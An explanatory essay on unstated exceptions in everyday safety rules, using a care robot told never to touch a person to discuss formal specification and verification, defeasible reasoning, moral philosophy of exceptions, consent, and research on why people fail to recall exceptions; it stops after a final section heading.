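# Unstated exceptions in everyday safety rules: how to represent them and how to elicit them

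## What does "never touch a person" leave unsaid?

A rule has an implicit exception when its wording covers a case that the person who stated it would want to exclude. Everyday safety rules have many such exceptions. A parent who tells a child never to open the door to strangers does not mean a firefighter during a fire, and nobody expects a lifeguard to obey the "no running" sign beside the pool. This causes little trouble between people because listeners usually supply the exceptions themselves.

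Leaving exceptions unsaid causes more trouble when people give the rule to a machine. Engineers who want strong assurance about a robot write its safety rules in a formal language and use software to check the robot's behaviour against them. The software checks only what the engineers wrote, not what the speaker took for granted, so a robot can pass every check and still do something the speaker would find appalling.

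### A care robot and six cases

Suppose a company builds a care robot for private homes. It fetches things, tidies, carries cups and plates, and has arms strong enough to lift an adult. Before delivery, the makers ask the elderly person who will live with it what it must not do. The resident says firmly that it must never touch a person, and the makers write that down. Six situations then come up.

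- The resident chokes on a piece of food and cannot breathe. Nobody else is at home.
- The resident has slid from a chair to the floor, is unhurt, and asks the robot for help getting up.
- A loaded shelf is coming off the wall above a visitor who has not noticed it. A push would get the visitor clear.
- The resident lies unconscious, having some months earlier refused treatment in writing.
- The robot passes the resident a cup, and its gripper brushes the resident's hand.
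- A nurse who has come to give an injection asks the robot to hold the patient still.

Commands have unstated exceptions too. In Robohub's *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'* (2016), the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz describes an elder-care robot whose forgetful owner orders it to wash clothes that have just come out of the washer, and imagines a kitchen robot ordered to lift a knife and walk forward while it stands behind a human chef. In such cases the robot should refuse, which usually means staying where it is. An exception to a prohibition demands more of the robot because it has to act. The care robot would have to touch someone after its makers had promised that it never would, and a wrongly granted exception could injure that person.

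### Specification, world model and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the problem precise with a framework for giving AI systems a quantitative guarantee of safety. The framework has three components. A safety specification is a formal statement of what a system may and may not do. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including uncertainty about those effects. A verifier is a program or procedure that uses the world model to check whether the system meets its specification. It may produce a complete proof or something weaker, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

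One of their own examples is a household robot for people who need support at home. Its specification includes moving safely around people and "ensuring no harm comes to humans". They admit that harm is hard to formalise, since people dispute the borderline cases. They also grade specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in every context. Hand-written rules about limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise are level 3.

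"Never touch a person" is a rule of that modest sort, with contact as a proxy for the harm that worries the resident. The rule is attractive because it is short and a sensor can detect contact far more easily than harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy which tracks harm in normal situations may stop doing so once a system optimises for the proxy. In the choking case, avoiding contact fails to prevent harm even without such optimisation.

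Work on the framework has since moved towards the specification. ARIA, a British public research agency, runs a £59m programme around these ideas, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general-purpose models were likely to acquire many of the needed skills anyway. In the programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, the current director, Nora Ammann, moves £18m from machine learning into verification tools and puts cybersecurity first among the applications. The programme ends in late 2027.

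In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. Ammann argues that as proof scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so humans must audit these. The thesis therefore also calls for better elicitation, meaning ways of getting people to state what they want a system to do or avoid, even when their knowledge is tacit or partial. The resident's unspoken exception for choking is an example of tacit knowledge.

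In robotics, formal checks already sometimes differ from the instructions they are meant to test. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, cites an analysis of failed robot runs. In about a quarter of them, the test for success included a condition missing from the instruction or contradicted the instruction.

### The rule as a formula

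In the notation of temporal logic, which describes how things change over time, the resident's rule becomes

□¬touch(robot, person)

The sign ¬ means "not", "person" stands for any person, and the box means "always". In the specification language TLA+, "always P" is true when P holds in the current state and in every future one (Wayne, 2026, *What TLA+ can and can't check*). A verifier tests this on every behaviour of the system, where a behaviour is one possible sequence of states. A condition that holds in every state of every behaviour is an invariant. Invariants are safety properties, which roughly require that something bad never happens, while liveness properties require that something good does happen.

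The robot's makers must decide what "touch" means before anyone can check the rule "never touch a person". Because people are hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model may allow a set of possible human behaviours and that the verifier should check them all. In some of those behaviours, the resident grabs the robot's arm. If "touch" meant any contact, no robot that shared a room with people could pass. The makers must therefore read it as contact that the robot causes.

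The table compares two robots in the choking case. One stays back whenever a person is in distress. The other can clear a blocked airway with abdominal thrusts, and does so.

| State | Robot that stays back | Contact? | Robot that helps | Contact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Resident eats | No | Resident eats | No |
| 1 | Airway blocked | No | Airway blocked | No |
| 2 | Resident unconscious | No | Robot gives abdominal thrusts | Yes |
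| 3 | Resident dead | No | Resident breathes | No |

For the robot that stays back, ¬touch is true in all four states. If ¬touch is also true in every other behaviour that the world model allows, the verifier correctly certifies the robot. The helping robot breaks the invariant in state 2, so the verifier rejects it and can produce the rescue as a counterexample. The resident is breathing in state 3, but this doesn't affect the result because the formula contains no term for breathing.

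The world model is accurate, even in predicting the resident's death, and the proof has no gaps. The error is that the makers' specification doesn't match what the resident intended, and a faster or more powerful verifier wouldn't fix that. A robot that phones for an ambulance and one that does nothing would both get the certificate, since neither touches anyone.

An obvious repair, adding the liveness property that whenever someone chokes, they eventually breathe again, does not loosen the first rule. If the world model includes a case where only the robot's hands can clear the airway in time, no robot can satisfy both requirements, and the verifier must reject every design.

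Checking the robot while it runs gives the same result. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory safety rules into monitors that pass, modify or block each action a robot's controller proposes. A monitor built faithfully from the resident's sentence would have to stop the arm on its way to the choking resident. This limit is general. *SafeInferCom* (2026), which checks robots' task plans as a language model writes them, states that its guarantee is relative to the specification supplied and does not cover omissions in the symbolic model.

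### Rules that a further fact can defeat

The makers wrote a strict rule, one whose conclusion follows whenever its conditions hold. The resident almost certainly had a defeasible rule in mind, one that settles what to do unless a further fact, called a defeater, stops it from doing so. For example, the fact that the resident is choking would be a defeater.

The idea is much older than robotics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls an argument defeasible when it is rationally compelling but not deductively valid. Its premises support the conclusion, but more information may undo that support. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that certain conditions can defeat the claim that a contract exists even when the facts meet the standard definition of a contract. Ordinary deductive logic cannot represent this kind of reasoning because it is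 monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Logicians have built non-monotonic logics to represent it.

Robots can already plan under rules of this form. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated arm that pushed a cube across a grid of nine cells. One defeasible rule put the centre cell off limits, and a second, higher-ranked rule permitted entry when a sign showed green. A planner that discarded forbidden moves kept the cube out of illegal cells in 64.7 per cent of runs, 5.9 times as often as a planner with no rules. Allowing a margin for error about the cube's position raised the figure to 88.7 per cent. A machine can therefore act on a rule with an exception, though imperfectly, once someone has written the exception down, but the resident wrote none.

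### Outweighing the rule's reason, or removing it

The philosopher John Pollock, whose subject was belief, divided defeaters into two kinds. If a wall looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. A rebutting defeater is a reason for the opposite conclusion, such as a trustworthy decorator saying that the wall is white. An undercutting defeater breaks the usual link between the reason and the conclusion, as when all the light in the room turns out to be red. The red light is no evidence that the wall is some other colour, since a red wall would look red in it too, but it makes the wall's appearance weak evidence of its colour.

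The falling shelf is a rebutting defeater for the resident's rule. Every reason against contact still applies, since the visitor has not agreed to it and a shove from a strong arm may hurt, but there is a weightier reason to push. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, use a similar case to illustrate how outcomes can override rules. People accept a general rule against harmful contact without consent, but it is permissible to push someone out of the path of a speeding train.

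The resident's request for help getting up is an undercutting defeater if the rule exists to spare people unwanted contact. The resident wants this contact, so the rule's reason does not apply and does not need to be outweighed. Awad and colleagues treat agreement and good outcomes as separate grounds for an exception. Their example of agreement is taking coffee grounds from a colleague's desk when the colleague would consent.

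The difference affects what the robot has to know. In the shelf case, it has to know the stakes, because the case for a shove would be weak if the falling object were an empty cardboard box. The request for help doesn't need an emergency to justify it, since the resident may simply prefer the robot's arm to the edge of the chair. But how the request is classified depends on the resident's reason for the rule, which the resident never gave. If the worry was that a powerful gripper might break a bone, the request doesn't address that worry, and the need for help must outweigh it. Makers who ask only when the rule should give way won't learn the reason for it.

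Defeaters can have defeaters of their own. A threat to life would ordinarily defeat the rule for an unconscious resident, partly because most people in that state would presumably agree to a rescue. The written refusal removes that presumption, so the rule may apply again. It is less clear how far the rule applies, because a person who has refused treatment may not have refused being rolled onto one side to keep the airway open. The nurse's request is harder still, because the robot would be holding the patient, and the nurse's request alone does not make that contact wanted. The contact would be wanted if the patient also asked for it.

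An implicit exception is a case that the rule plainly covers and its author could have foreseen, but in which the author would not want the rule followed. Choking, for example, is a familiar danger that the resident knew about but did not mention. Three other problems are easy to confuse with an implicit exception. A vague word leaves doubt about whether the rule covers the case at all, as when a gripper brushes a hand and people wonder if that counts as touching. An unforeseeable case is one that nobody could have known about when the resident spoke. In a disagreement, two people want different things in the same case, as when the nurse wants the patient held and the patient does not.

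## Are unstated exceptions part of the rule, or do they override it?

Almost everyone would want the care robot to clear the choking resident's airway, but philosophers and lawyers disagree about what happens to the rule "never touch a person" when it does. Perhaps the rule never covered rescue and the resident just left that part out, or perhaps it did cover rescue and something more important overrode it. The robot uses its hands either way. The difference matters afterwards, because someone who has overridden a rule may owe an explanation that someone who followed it does not.

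### The stated rule as shorthand

One answer is that the exceptions are part of the rule and the spoken sentence is a shortened version of it. The philosopher Henry Richardson developed this view in a 1990 article on specifying norms. To specify a norm is to narrow it with clauses about who, where, when, why or by what means, until it no longer conflicts with another norm. For example, "a robot must never touch a person" might become "a robot must never touch a person except to save that person's life". Russ Shafer-Landau has applied the same method to rights, arguing that a right can be absolute if its scope is specific enough to exclude the difficult cases.

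Said Achmiz gives a blunter version in *The Real Rules Have No Exceptions* (2019), a post on the online forum LessWrong. Someone with a rule against eating cookies comes across what are supposedly the best cookies in the state. If that person eats them and calls it a legitimate exception, they must already have had some criterion for which exceptions are legitimate. Achmiz argues that the stated rule together with that criterion "is the actual rule", and that talk of exceptions is a way of not admitting it. He concludes that anyone who meets a real exception should immediately replace the old rule with one that accounts for such cases and is as simple as possible.

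On this account, the resident's actual rule always included an exception for choking, and a robot that gives abdominal thrusts fully complies with it. This fits how people talk. If shown the choking case, the resident would probably say "of course I didn't mean that" rather than "I've changed my mind".

The difficulty is finding out what the rest of the rule is. Replacing a rule whenever an exception turns up works for a rule about cookies, where finding an exception late does little harm, but a resident may die if the robot learns of the choking exception only when the resident chokes. People can try to imagine exceptions beforehand, but the criterion may still rest on judgement they can't put into words. Achmiz has conceded this, adding that the advice is meant for people and not for robots. In that case, "the actual rule" just means whatever the resident would decide, and the makers can't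 write that into a safety specification.

A defender can answer that a few broad clauses cover many cases. In Jewish law, one general principle, *pikuach nefesh*, suspends nearly every commandment when a life is in danger, so the commandments don't each need a life-saving clause. A clause like that would cover both the choking and the falling shelf. But it would also let the robot resuscitate the resident who had refused treatment in writing, so it needs its own exception.

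### A reason that another reason outweighs

In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) considers someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up. Breaking the promise is justified, but the promise still creates what Ross calls a prima facie duty, meaning that keeping it would be the person's actual duty if the act were not also of some other morally significant kind. Missing the appointment tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise and tends to be right because it relieves distress. Whether an act is the person's actual duty depends on all of its morally significant features.

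Ross's theory falls between two simpler ones. Kant held that duties such as keeping promises allow no exception for relieving distress. G. E. Moore held that the only duty is to produce the most good. Ross argues against Moore that if keeping a promise and helping a stranger would do equal good, people would not hesitate to keep the promise, so the promise must carry weight of its own. In his view, helping becomes the duty only when it would do very great good and the promise is comparatively trivial.

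The makers of the care robot are in much the same position, since they promised the resident that it would never touch anyone. On Ross's account, relieving distress is also a prima facie duty, and when the resident chokes, it outweighs the promise without cancelling it. A robot that stands back has therefore failed to do something it had reason to do. A rule with a rescue clause, by contrast, only permits the touch, so a robot that watched the resident die would still comply with it.

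Ross also thinks the duty not to injure people is more stringent than the duty to benefit them, and abdominal thrusts can injure. His example is killing one person to keep another alive. Choking is an easier case because the thrusts risk bruising the ribs of the same person they help to breathe.

The main evidence for this view is what people still feel and owe after a justified breach. People who rightly break a promise to relieve distress, Ross writes, "do not for a moment cease to recognize" the duty to keep it. He adds that they feel compunction, though not shame, and ought to make it up to the other person somehow. In an example Joel Feinberg gave in 1978, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Most people think that the hiker did the right thing and should still pay the owner. That obligation is hard to explain if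 the owner's right always had an exception for blizzards.

Someone who favours built-in exceptions can reply that a second rule requires payment from anyone who uses a cabin this way. That is a fair reply, because the debt alone doesn't prove that the first rule still applied. But the second rule also needs a justification, and the obvious one is that the owner had a claim that the blizzard didn't remove.

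The resident's claim would be against the company, since a robot can hardly owe anybody anything. The claim is also modest, because Ross's duties of reparation rest on a previous wrongful act and the rescue was not wrongful. The company owes the resident something because it could not keep its promise, which suggests an explanation, and perhaps an apology, more than damages.

The weak point is how the duties are weighed. Ross says that no principle leads from the prima facie duties to a verdict on a particular act, and compares the task to judging the beauty of a poem. The result is only ever a considered opinion, which a verifier can't check a robot against, so the makers would have to do the weighing in advance. Mitchell Berman, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* (2024), says that in legal systems, weighted principles, which can conflict, partly determine the decisive norms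 that lawyers call rules. The makers could likewise argue about weights while drafting and give the robot only the resulting rule.

### An "unless" that no list completes

Hart's 1949 paper on defeasible claims, such as the claim that a contract exists, suggests that drafting may never finish. *The Syntax of Legal Exceptions* (Kotsoglou, 2017) recounts that Hart distinguished two ways for a defendant to resist such a claim. The defendant can deny a fact, for example that there was an offer or an acceptance, or can admit all the facts and plead a further circumstance that brings the case under a recognised exception. Hart thought that concepts that work this way could not be described without the word "unless", and he called them "defeasible", a term he borrowed from property law.

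Hart later gave up the paper's other main thesis, that saying a person did something ascribes responsibility rather than describes an event, but the idea of defeasibility survived. Loui (1995) found in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism* that even the critics considered defeasibility the most agreeable part of the paper.

By 1961 Hart had gone further, arguing that a rule with an "unless" is still a rule even when nobody can list all its exceptions in advance. This view fits the resident, who might say "unless it's an emergency or something like that" and be unable to say more. Choking then falls under an "unless" that was part of the rule from the start, even though nobody had listed choking as an exception.

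Legal theorists dispute whether rules must be open in this way. Frederick Schauer's *On the Open Texture of Law* (2011) argues that Hart was wrong to think law is necessarily defeasible. Schauer returns to the question in his Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Luís Duarte d'Almeida's *Allowing for Exceptions*. Richard Posner and Richard Tur hold that new exceptions are always possible in law, but Schauer considers this a feature of some legal systems at some times. Bayón's *Why Is Legal Reasoning Defeasible?* (2002) argues that legal reasoning may be defeasible in a limited sense, because justification in law depends on coherence, even if the norms themselves are not defeasible.

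If Schauer is right, the robot's makers decide whether its list of exceptions is open. They can let the robot recognise new exceptions as it meets them, or they can reserve that power for themselves and have the robot follow the existing list. A robot with a closed list that omits choking lets the resident die. The makers can't blame the nature of rules for that death, because they chose who could add to the list.

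Duarte d'Almeida's book is about how an exception differs from any other condition of a rule. Wording alone doesn't distinguish them, because lawyers can often rewrite one as the other. In an example from Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a speed limit with an exception for emergencies becomes a rule that people who are not driving to the hospital while pregnant or ill must not exceed 60 miles per hour. Duarte d'Almeida thinks the difference is in the burden of proof. The side invoking the rule must show that it applies, but the other side must show that an exception does, so a court can convict without first ruling out every possible defence.

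A robot at a dinner table has to act on incomplete evidence. Suppose the resident is coughing hard and the robot can't tell whether the airway is blocked. If rescue is an exception, the robot must establish that there is an emergency before it may touch the resident. If "not in an emergency" is one of the rule's own conditions, the ban on touching applies only once the robot has established that there is no emergency, so it may touch the resident while it is still unsure. When the facts are known, the two wordings give the same result.

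The makers must also decide how much proof the robot needs before it acts, as criminal courts do with self-defence. If it has to be certain that a resident is choking, it may still be checking when they lose consciousness, but if it acts when choking is merely probable, it will sometimes squeeze a person who only needed to cough.

### Reasons that change with the case

All the positions so far assume that contact counts against an act, or at least that a rule about contact is worth having. By contrast, Jonathan Dancy's holism, as *Particularism and Holism* summarises it, is the claim that a fact that favours an act in one situation can count against it in another. Borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to that person. But if the lender stole it from a library, Dancy says, the borrower has no reason to return it to the lender, not even an outweighed one.

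Many who accept this become particularists, who doubt that morality depends on principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* summarises their view as holding that principles are "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need, and that relying on them may lead to error. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* traces the view to the observation that exceptions are common and that exceptions to exceptions are not unusual. The unconscious resident with a written refusal is an exception to an exception. A particularist can say that nothing counts against touching the choking resident in this situation, so there is nothing to explain or apologise for afterwards.

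Holism doesn't by itself get rid of principles, however, because a principle can mention the circumstances that switch a reason off: return what you borrow, unless the lender stole it. Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, explored the ground in between. Garrett Cullity defended a weak particularism, on which context changes some reasons and leaves others alone. Richard Holton kept principles and added a closing clause to each, "that's it", which means roughly that no further fact brings the case under a principle that supersedes this one. The resident's rule becomes

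touch ∧ that's it → wrong

where ∧ means "and" and the arrow means "if … then". When the robot pats a visitor on the back for no reason, both conditions hold and the pat is wrong. When the resident chokes, "that's it" is false, so the principle yields no verdict. Another principle takes over, saying that a touch which clears a blocked airway is permissible, and that's it. A written refusal of treatment makes that clause false in turn. Holton can thus have exceptions, and exceptions to them, within ordinary monotonic logic. The new fact does not undo a valid argument, but shows that one of its premises was false.

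*The Whole Truth About the Law* applies the idea to legal AI, where the usual methods can't represent a dispute about whether a rule admits exceptions. *Exceptions and Supersession* rejects Holton's account as a way to represent legal rules. A more practical problem for a robot is that no sensor detects "that's it". The robot would have to assume the clause whenever it knew of no reason not to, and the default logics of Raymond Reiter and John Horty formalize this kind of assumption.

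Other philosophers make the hedge more informative. Knoks (2020), in *Moral Principles*, builds three formal models. One covers hedged principles, whose "unless" clauses specify when they don't apply. Another covers contributory principles, such as Ross's, which state only what counts for or against an act. The third combines the two. Väyrynen, in *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, ties the hedge to whatever explains why the principle holds. On that view, the contact rule wouldn't apply where contact lacked the feature that makes it objectionable, but the resident never said what that feature was.

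*Moral Principles as Generics* (2023) compares principles to sentences like "Tigers are striped", which stays true although some tigers have no stripes. That may best describe how the resident was using "never". But on the same account, principles are not suited to settling the moral status of particular acts, which is the one thing the makers need from the robot's rule. Full particularism would be even worse for the makers, because they would have to trust the robot's moral sensitivity case by case, with no rule for a verifier to check.

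### Consent: an exception, or no wrong at all?

The resident who asks for help getting up fits none of these positions neatly. The resident said only "touch", which could mean all contact or only unwanted contact. If the rule forbids only unwanted contact, it doesn't cover this request, just as a 20 mph limit on vehicles doesn't cover a runner (an example from Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). If it forbids all contact, the request needs an exception.

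The same choice arises in criminal law. Kotsoglou reports that Duarte d'Almeida asks why lawyers treat self-defence as an exception to murder but don't think of consent as an exception to rape. The absence of consent is part of the wrong of rape. Duarte d'Almeida insists that the explanation can't simply be how a legislator happened to draft the offence.

In *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) use tort law, the law of private wrongs, to address this question for robots. They quote the remark that consent can turn a battery into a boxing match. Consent here is usually understood to mean that the boxer commits no battery, rather than that he commits one with a good excuse. But Sarathy and colleagues distinguish several kinds of consent, and only some work this way.

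Actual consent is a person's real willingness, whether expressed in words or conduct, and it removes the wrong. If the resident holds out an arm and wants the robot to take it, the robot does nothing that calls for an apology. Apparent consent is weaker. Suppose a nurse measures the blood pressure of a patient who has never seen a doctor and who, unknown to the nurse, hates being touched. The nurse reasonably believes that the patient agrees, so the touch is permitted, but according to Sarathy and colleagues it is still morally wrong. Likewise, if the resident holds out an arm without wanting the robot to take it, taking it can be excused but is still wrong.

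Presumed consent covers cases where the actor knows that the person has not agreed but reasonably believes that they would if asked. For example, a bystander who pushes a child out of the way of traffic is not liable if the child breaks an arm as a result. The choking resident who can no longer respond is also such a case, although this resident has said "never". The danger of death still gives the robot good grounds to think that the resident would agree. The law places a high burden on anyone who relies on presumed consent and requires a further justification for the contact.

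Constructive consent is the only kind of consent that can apply despite an explicit objection, as when a police officer makes a protesting driver wait at the scene of an accident. It depends on what a reasonable person would agree to. Sarathy and colleagues call it controversial and say it covers minor acts, so it would be a poor basis for resuscitating someone who had refused.

Consent can also fail when the signal is clear. It is not legally valid if the person lacks the capacity to give it, and people can attach conditions to it or withdraw it at any time. A resident with advanced dementia who reaches for the robot may want the contact but be unable to legally consent to it.

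### Writing the choice into the specification

If the exceptions are simply part of the rule, the makers can replace the original formula with

□(touch(robot, person) → consent(person) ∨ emergency(person))

where ∨ means "or". At all times, if the robot touches someone, that person consents or is in an emergency. A robot that saves the resident and goes straight back to the washing-up satisfies this. If the rule survives being overridden, the makers need a second formula as well:

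□(touch(robot, person) ∧ ¬consent(person) → ◇explain(person))

The diamond means "eventually", so every touch without consent must be followed by an explanation at some point. In practice, the makers would set a deadline. A robot that rescues someone and returns to the washing-up without ever explaining now breaks the rule. The makers could also require the robot to attempt a rescue whenever someone is choking and has not refused help. That requirement would have conflicted with the flat ban, but a robot can satisfy both it and the new contact rule.

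The formulas leave open what the robot needs to know before it acts. One reasonable way to fill that in is this:

| Situation | What the robot needs before touching | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Resident asks for help up | A clear request, not withdrawn | Nothing |
| Robot misreads a gesture as a request | Reasonable grounds for the belief | Stop, apologise, record the error |
| Resident chokes | Strong signs of a blocked airway, no known refusal | Explain to the resident, report to the company |
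| Unconscious resident has refused treatment | Evidence that the refusal doesn't cover this contact | Explain and report any contact made |

Consent counts as an exception by Duarte d'Almeida's test, because the robot has to establish it before acting. But a touch that the resident really wanted leaves nothing to put right afterwards, which suggests that it wasn't wrong and so needed no exception. The makers can accept both results, because a robot with strong arms should wait for evidence of a request even if a touch that was really requested needs no excuse.

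The makers should be more careful about calling the rule complete. Ross did not claim that his list of prima facie duties was complete, and even a full list would not yield verdicts without weights. Achmiz's standard is a rule to which no legitimate exception will ever turn up, and nobody can confirm that a rule meets it by inspecting the formula. Holton's clause covers every exception, but only by referring to facts that the robot may not have. The makers can honestly make the narrower claim that the rule contains every exception they have agreed to, and that the robot will treat any other contact as forbidden until they revise it.

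## Why do people forget exceptions until they are shown a case?

The resident knows that people choke and would want to be rescued, but did not mention choking when the makers asked what the robot must never do. Psychologists distinguish recall, bringing something to mind unaided, from recognition, judging something already in view. Someone writing a shopping list may forget flour, then remember it on seeing a bag in the shop. The makers' question required recall, while a description of someone choking would have required only recognition, which is usually easier.

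The experiments relevant to this gap are about objectives, values and everyday inferences. No participant was asked for a safety rule, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how many exceptions a resident will miss. But the experiments do help explain why a sensible person might miss an obvious exception.

### Objectives that people recognise but do not list

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to imagine choosing a business school and to write down every objective relevant to the choice. The students then saw a list of 28 objectives, such as location and the availability of electives. They ticked those that mattered to them and marked the ones they had already written down in some form. The 62 students who correctly completed the task ticked 13.6 objectives on average. They had written down 6.0 of these unaided and recognised the other 7.6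 only when they saw the list.

The students had recently made the decision in real life, yet many of the objectives they missed were important to them. On average, 4.0 of the ten objectives they ranked as most important were ones they had not thought of themselves. About 71 per cent had missed at least one of their top five, and 10 per cent had missed their most important one.

Bond and colleagues considered whether the students had simply not tried. If so, those who wrote the shortest lists should have recognised the most new objectives afterwards, but they did not. A later study gave 28 students who were looking for a summer internship more time. They had a week to think about their objectives, and the researchers reminded them partway through and encouraged them to consult other people. They still came up with, on average, only 6.8 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. On a nine-point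 scale of importance, they gave an average of 7.4 to the objectives they had thought of and 6.8 to those they had missed.

A ready-made list might also suggest objectives that people didn't already have, since ticking a box takes little effort. Bond and colleagues reply that the students were anonymous and were unlikely to have rated an objective as important if they had ticked it only to look thorough. In the internship study, they also included a fake objective, mentoring other employees, in the ratings. It scored only 2.9, so the students were not rating everything highly. But it was not on the list they had ticked from, so its score doesn't show how many would have ticked a plausible objective they didn't care about. The matching probably undercounted the objectives students had missed. One student claimed to have already written down "helps me make good networking contacts" because they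 had listed an enjoyable environment.

Keeney found a similar result at a new software company, Seagate Software, after interviewing 12 executives for about an hour each about its objectives for customers, shareholders and others. Their combined list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14, and only one had named more than half. The managers agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the company wanted, which is weaker evidence than a separate judgement from each executive. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, found that people also identified fewer than half of their alternatives when the full set was not readily apparent.

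### How the question narrows the search

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked students to list what mattered to them in choosing a poster for their room. The students then ticked items on a list of 36 and explained why they had left some of the ticked items off their own lists. Of 78 usable answers, 49 per cent blamed thinking that was too narrow and 36 per cent blamed thinking that was too shallow. One student said, "[I] got too focused and closed my mind around only a few things". Only 6 per cent said that they could not put their objectives into words.

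People's explanations of their own lapses are weak evidence, but this one fits earlier research on memory. People tend to remember things in groups. One item reminds them of others like it, but switching to a different group takes effort. A cue from the other group makes switching easier, which is why prompts can improve recall.

The word "robot" probably makes the resident think of heavy arms, cold grippers and machines that go wrong. People associate choking with first aid and ambulances, and nothing in the makers' question would bring it to mind. The question also asks what the robot must not do, whereas a rescue is something it should do. Nobody asked the resident for exceptions, while Bond's students were asked to list the same things that the researchers were counting.

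People may also fail to notice that a list is incomplete. A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people fault trees for a car that would not start, and left whole branches out of some. People who saw a shortened tree attributed more failures to the remaining category, "all other problems", but far fewer than the missing branches warranted. Bond and colleagues cite this "pruning bias" as another example of people working from too narrow a picture of a problem. The bias suggests that asking the resident to check a written rule would be a poor test of whether it is complete. A rule with clauses for rescue and for requests might look complete even though it has no clause for a refusal of treatment.

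### Values that people call absolute

Someone who forgets an objective just leaves it off a list, but the resident said "never", which seems to rule exceptions out. The closest research concerns protected values, which people say may not be traded for any benefit. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values*, suspected that some of these values were overgeneralisations, much as a person may agree that all apples are red without thinking of a green one.

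Baron and Leshner cite a 1983 survey of American attitudes by McClosky and Brill, in which 89 per cent of respondents agreed that they believed in free speech for all, whatever a person's views, but only 29 per cent agreed that groups like the Nazis and the Ku Klux Klan should be allowed to state their views on public television. Baron and Leshner caution that the two answers may be compatible, even though the gap looks like people making an exception to a principle when shown a concrete case. Someone can support free speech for everyone without thinking that it includes a right to appear on television.

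They avoided this problem by asking people to supply their own counterexamples. In their first experiment, an interviewer read 13 situations to 50 students, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or building a water system with lead pipes. The students said whether each one could be acceptable if the benefits were great enough or was never acceptable "no matter how great the benefits". They chose "never" 57 per cent of the time. The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would make these actions acceptable, and they succeeded for about half of their "never" answers. But they changed only 10 per cent of those answers.

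The figure is low because the students found no counterexample to nearly half of the values and usually kept their original answer even when they found one. A resident might likewise agree that the robot should help someone who is choking, then repeat that it must never touch anyone. Makers who waited for the resident to withdraw the rule would miss an exception that the resident had just accepted.

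The third experiment offered a wider range of answers, including that an action was unacceptable as a general rule but that exceptions should be made "if we are sure enough". Baron and Leshner counted a value as protected if the person chose none of the answers that began "acceptable if". When they challenged people to find a real-world counterexample, people found one for 34 per cent of the challenged values. Afterwards, 40 per cent of the values with a counterexample were no longer protected, compared with 5 per cent of those without.

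That difference is large, but it doesn't prove that the counterexamples caused the change. People may find a counterexample more easily when they were never strongly committed to the value. The overall share of protected values also fell only slightly, from 57 to 54 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Some values that people had not protected at first became protected when they answered again.

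The fourth experiment is better evidence of cause, because the researchers decided which values people would reconsider. They divided 63 people into groups by birthday. One group looked for counterexamples to all eight values, one to the first four, one to the other four and one to none. Among people who reconsidered half of the values, "never" answers fell from 48 to 34 per cent for those values but went from 46 to 47 per cent for the rest. The researchers suggested in the instructions that people might be able to imagine great enough benefits if they tried, so some of the fall may reflect a wish to give the expected answers.

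The other values did not change, and thinking of exceptions to some values did not lead people to look for exceptions to the others. The same may happen when someone writes several rules for a robot. If the resident has also said that the robot must never enter the bathroom, a long conversation about touching may not lead them to think of a fall in the shower.

Most of the counterexamples in this experiment involved trades between things of the same kind, such as sacrificing some lives to save more. People may have thought of them partly because they had just answered questions about trades like these. The choking case is similar, since the resident wants to avoid injury and the robot risks bruising the resident's ribs to prevent a death. These exceptions may be easier to think of than ones where the gain is only convenience, such as help getting out of a chair.

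Baron and Leshner found two further ways in which an absolute statement can be narrower than it sounds. One is that it may not apply when the risk is very small. In their sixth experiment, people judged whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might do harm, such as wiping out a wild plant. Some said that a given harm ruled the wheat out, yet in 43 per cent of those cases they approved it when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million. They approved it in under 8 per cent when the chance of harm was 1 in 10. Baron and Leshner suggest that people who call a value absolute have in mind a violation of a certain size and probability. The resident may likewise picture a gripper closing hard on an arm rather than brushing a hand while passing a cup.

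The other concerns conflicts. In the fifth experiment, people chose which of two government programmes to cut. When both programmes served protected values, they said 23 per cent of the time that such choices can always be avoided, against 12 per cent when neither did. They may have been partly right, since conflicts between protected values could be rarer. But a resident who thinks this way could remember choking and still not list it as an exception, assuming that a neighbour or an ambulance would always arrive in time.

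### Conclusions that people take back

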